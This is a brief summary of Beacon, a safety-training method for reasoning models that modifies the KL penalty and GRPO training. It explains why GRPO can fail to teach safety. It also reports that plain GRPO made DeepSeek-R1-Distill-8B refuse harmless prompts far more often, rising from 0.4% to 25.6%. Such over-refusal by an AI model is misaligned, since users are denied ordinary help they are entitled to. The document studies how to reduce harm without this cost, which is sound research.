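Beacon, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model on harmless prompts, where that model is worth copying, but leaves the policy free to change on harmful prompts.

They also identify one reason GRPO can fail to teach safety. If all the responses in a group are unsafe, they get the same reward, so none is better than average and the safety reward has no effect on the update. When a model answers safely 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe responses. In the other groups, an ordinary KL penalty still pulls the policy towards the unsafe reference. Beacon therefore also trains the model to reproduce a written safe response to each harmful prompt.

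In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, plain GRPO cut harmful responses on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 49.7% to 12.4%, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4% to 25.6%. With Beacon, 3.1% of responses were harmful, refusals stayed at 0.4%, and average reasoning accuracy was 67.9%, about the same as before training. On HarmBench, plain GRPO was slightly safer, with 18.8% harmful responses against 20.9% for Beacon. Beacon changes the rewards and the choice of training responses as well as the KL penalty, so these results don't isolate the penalty's effect.
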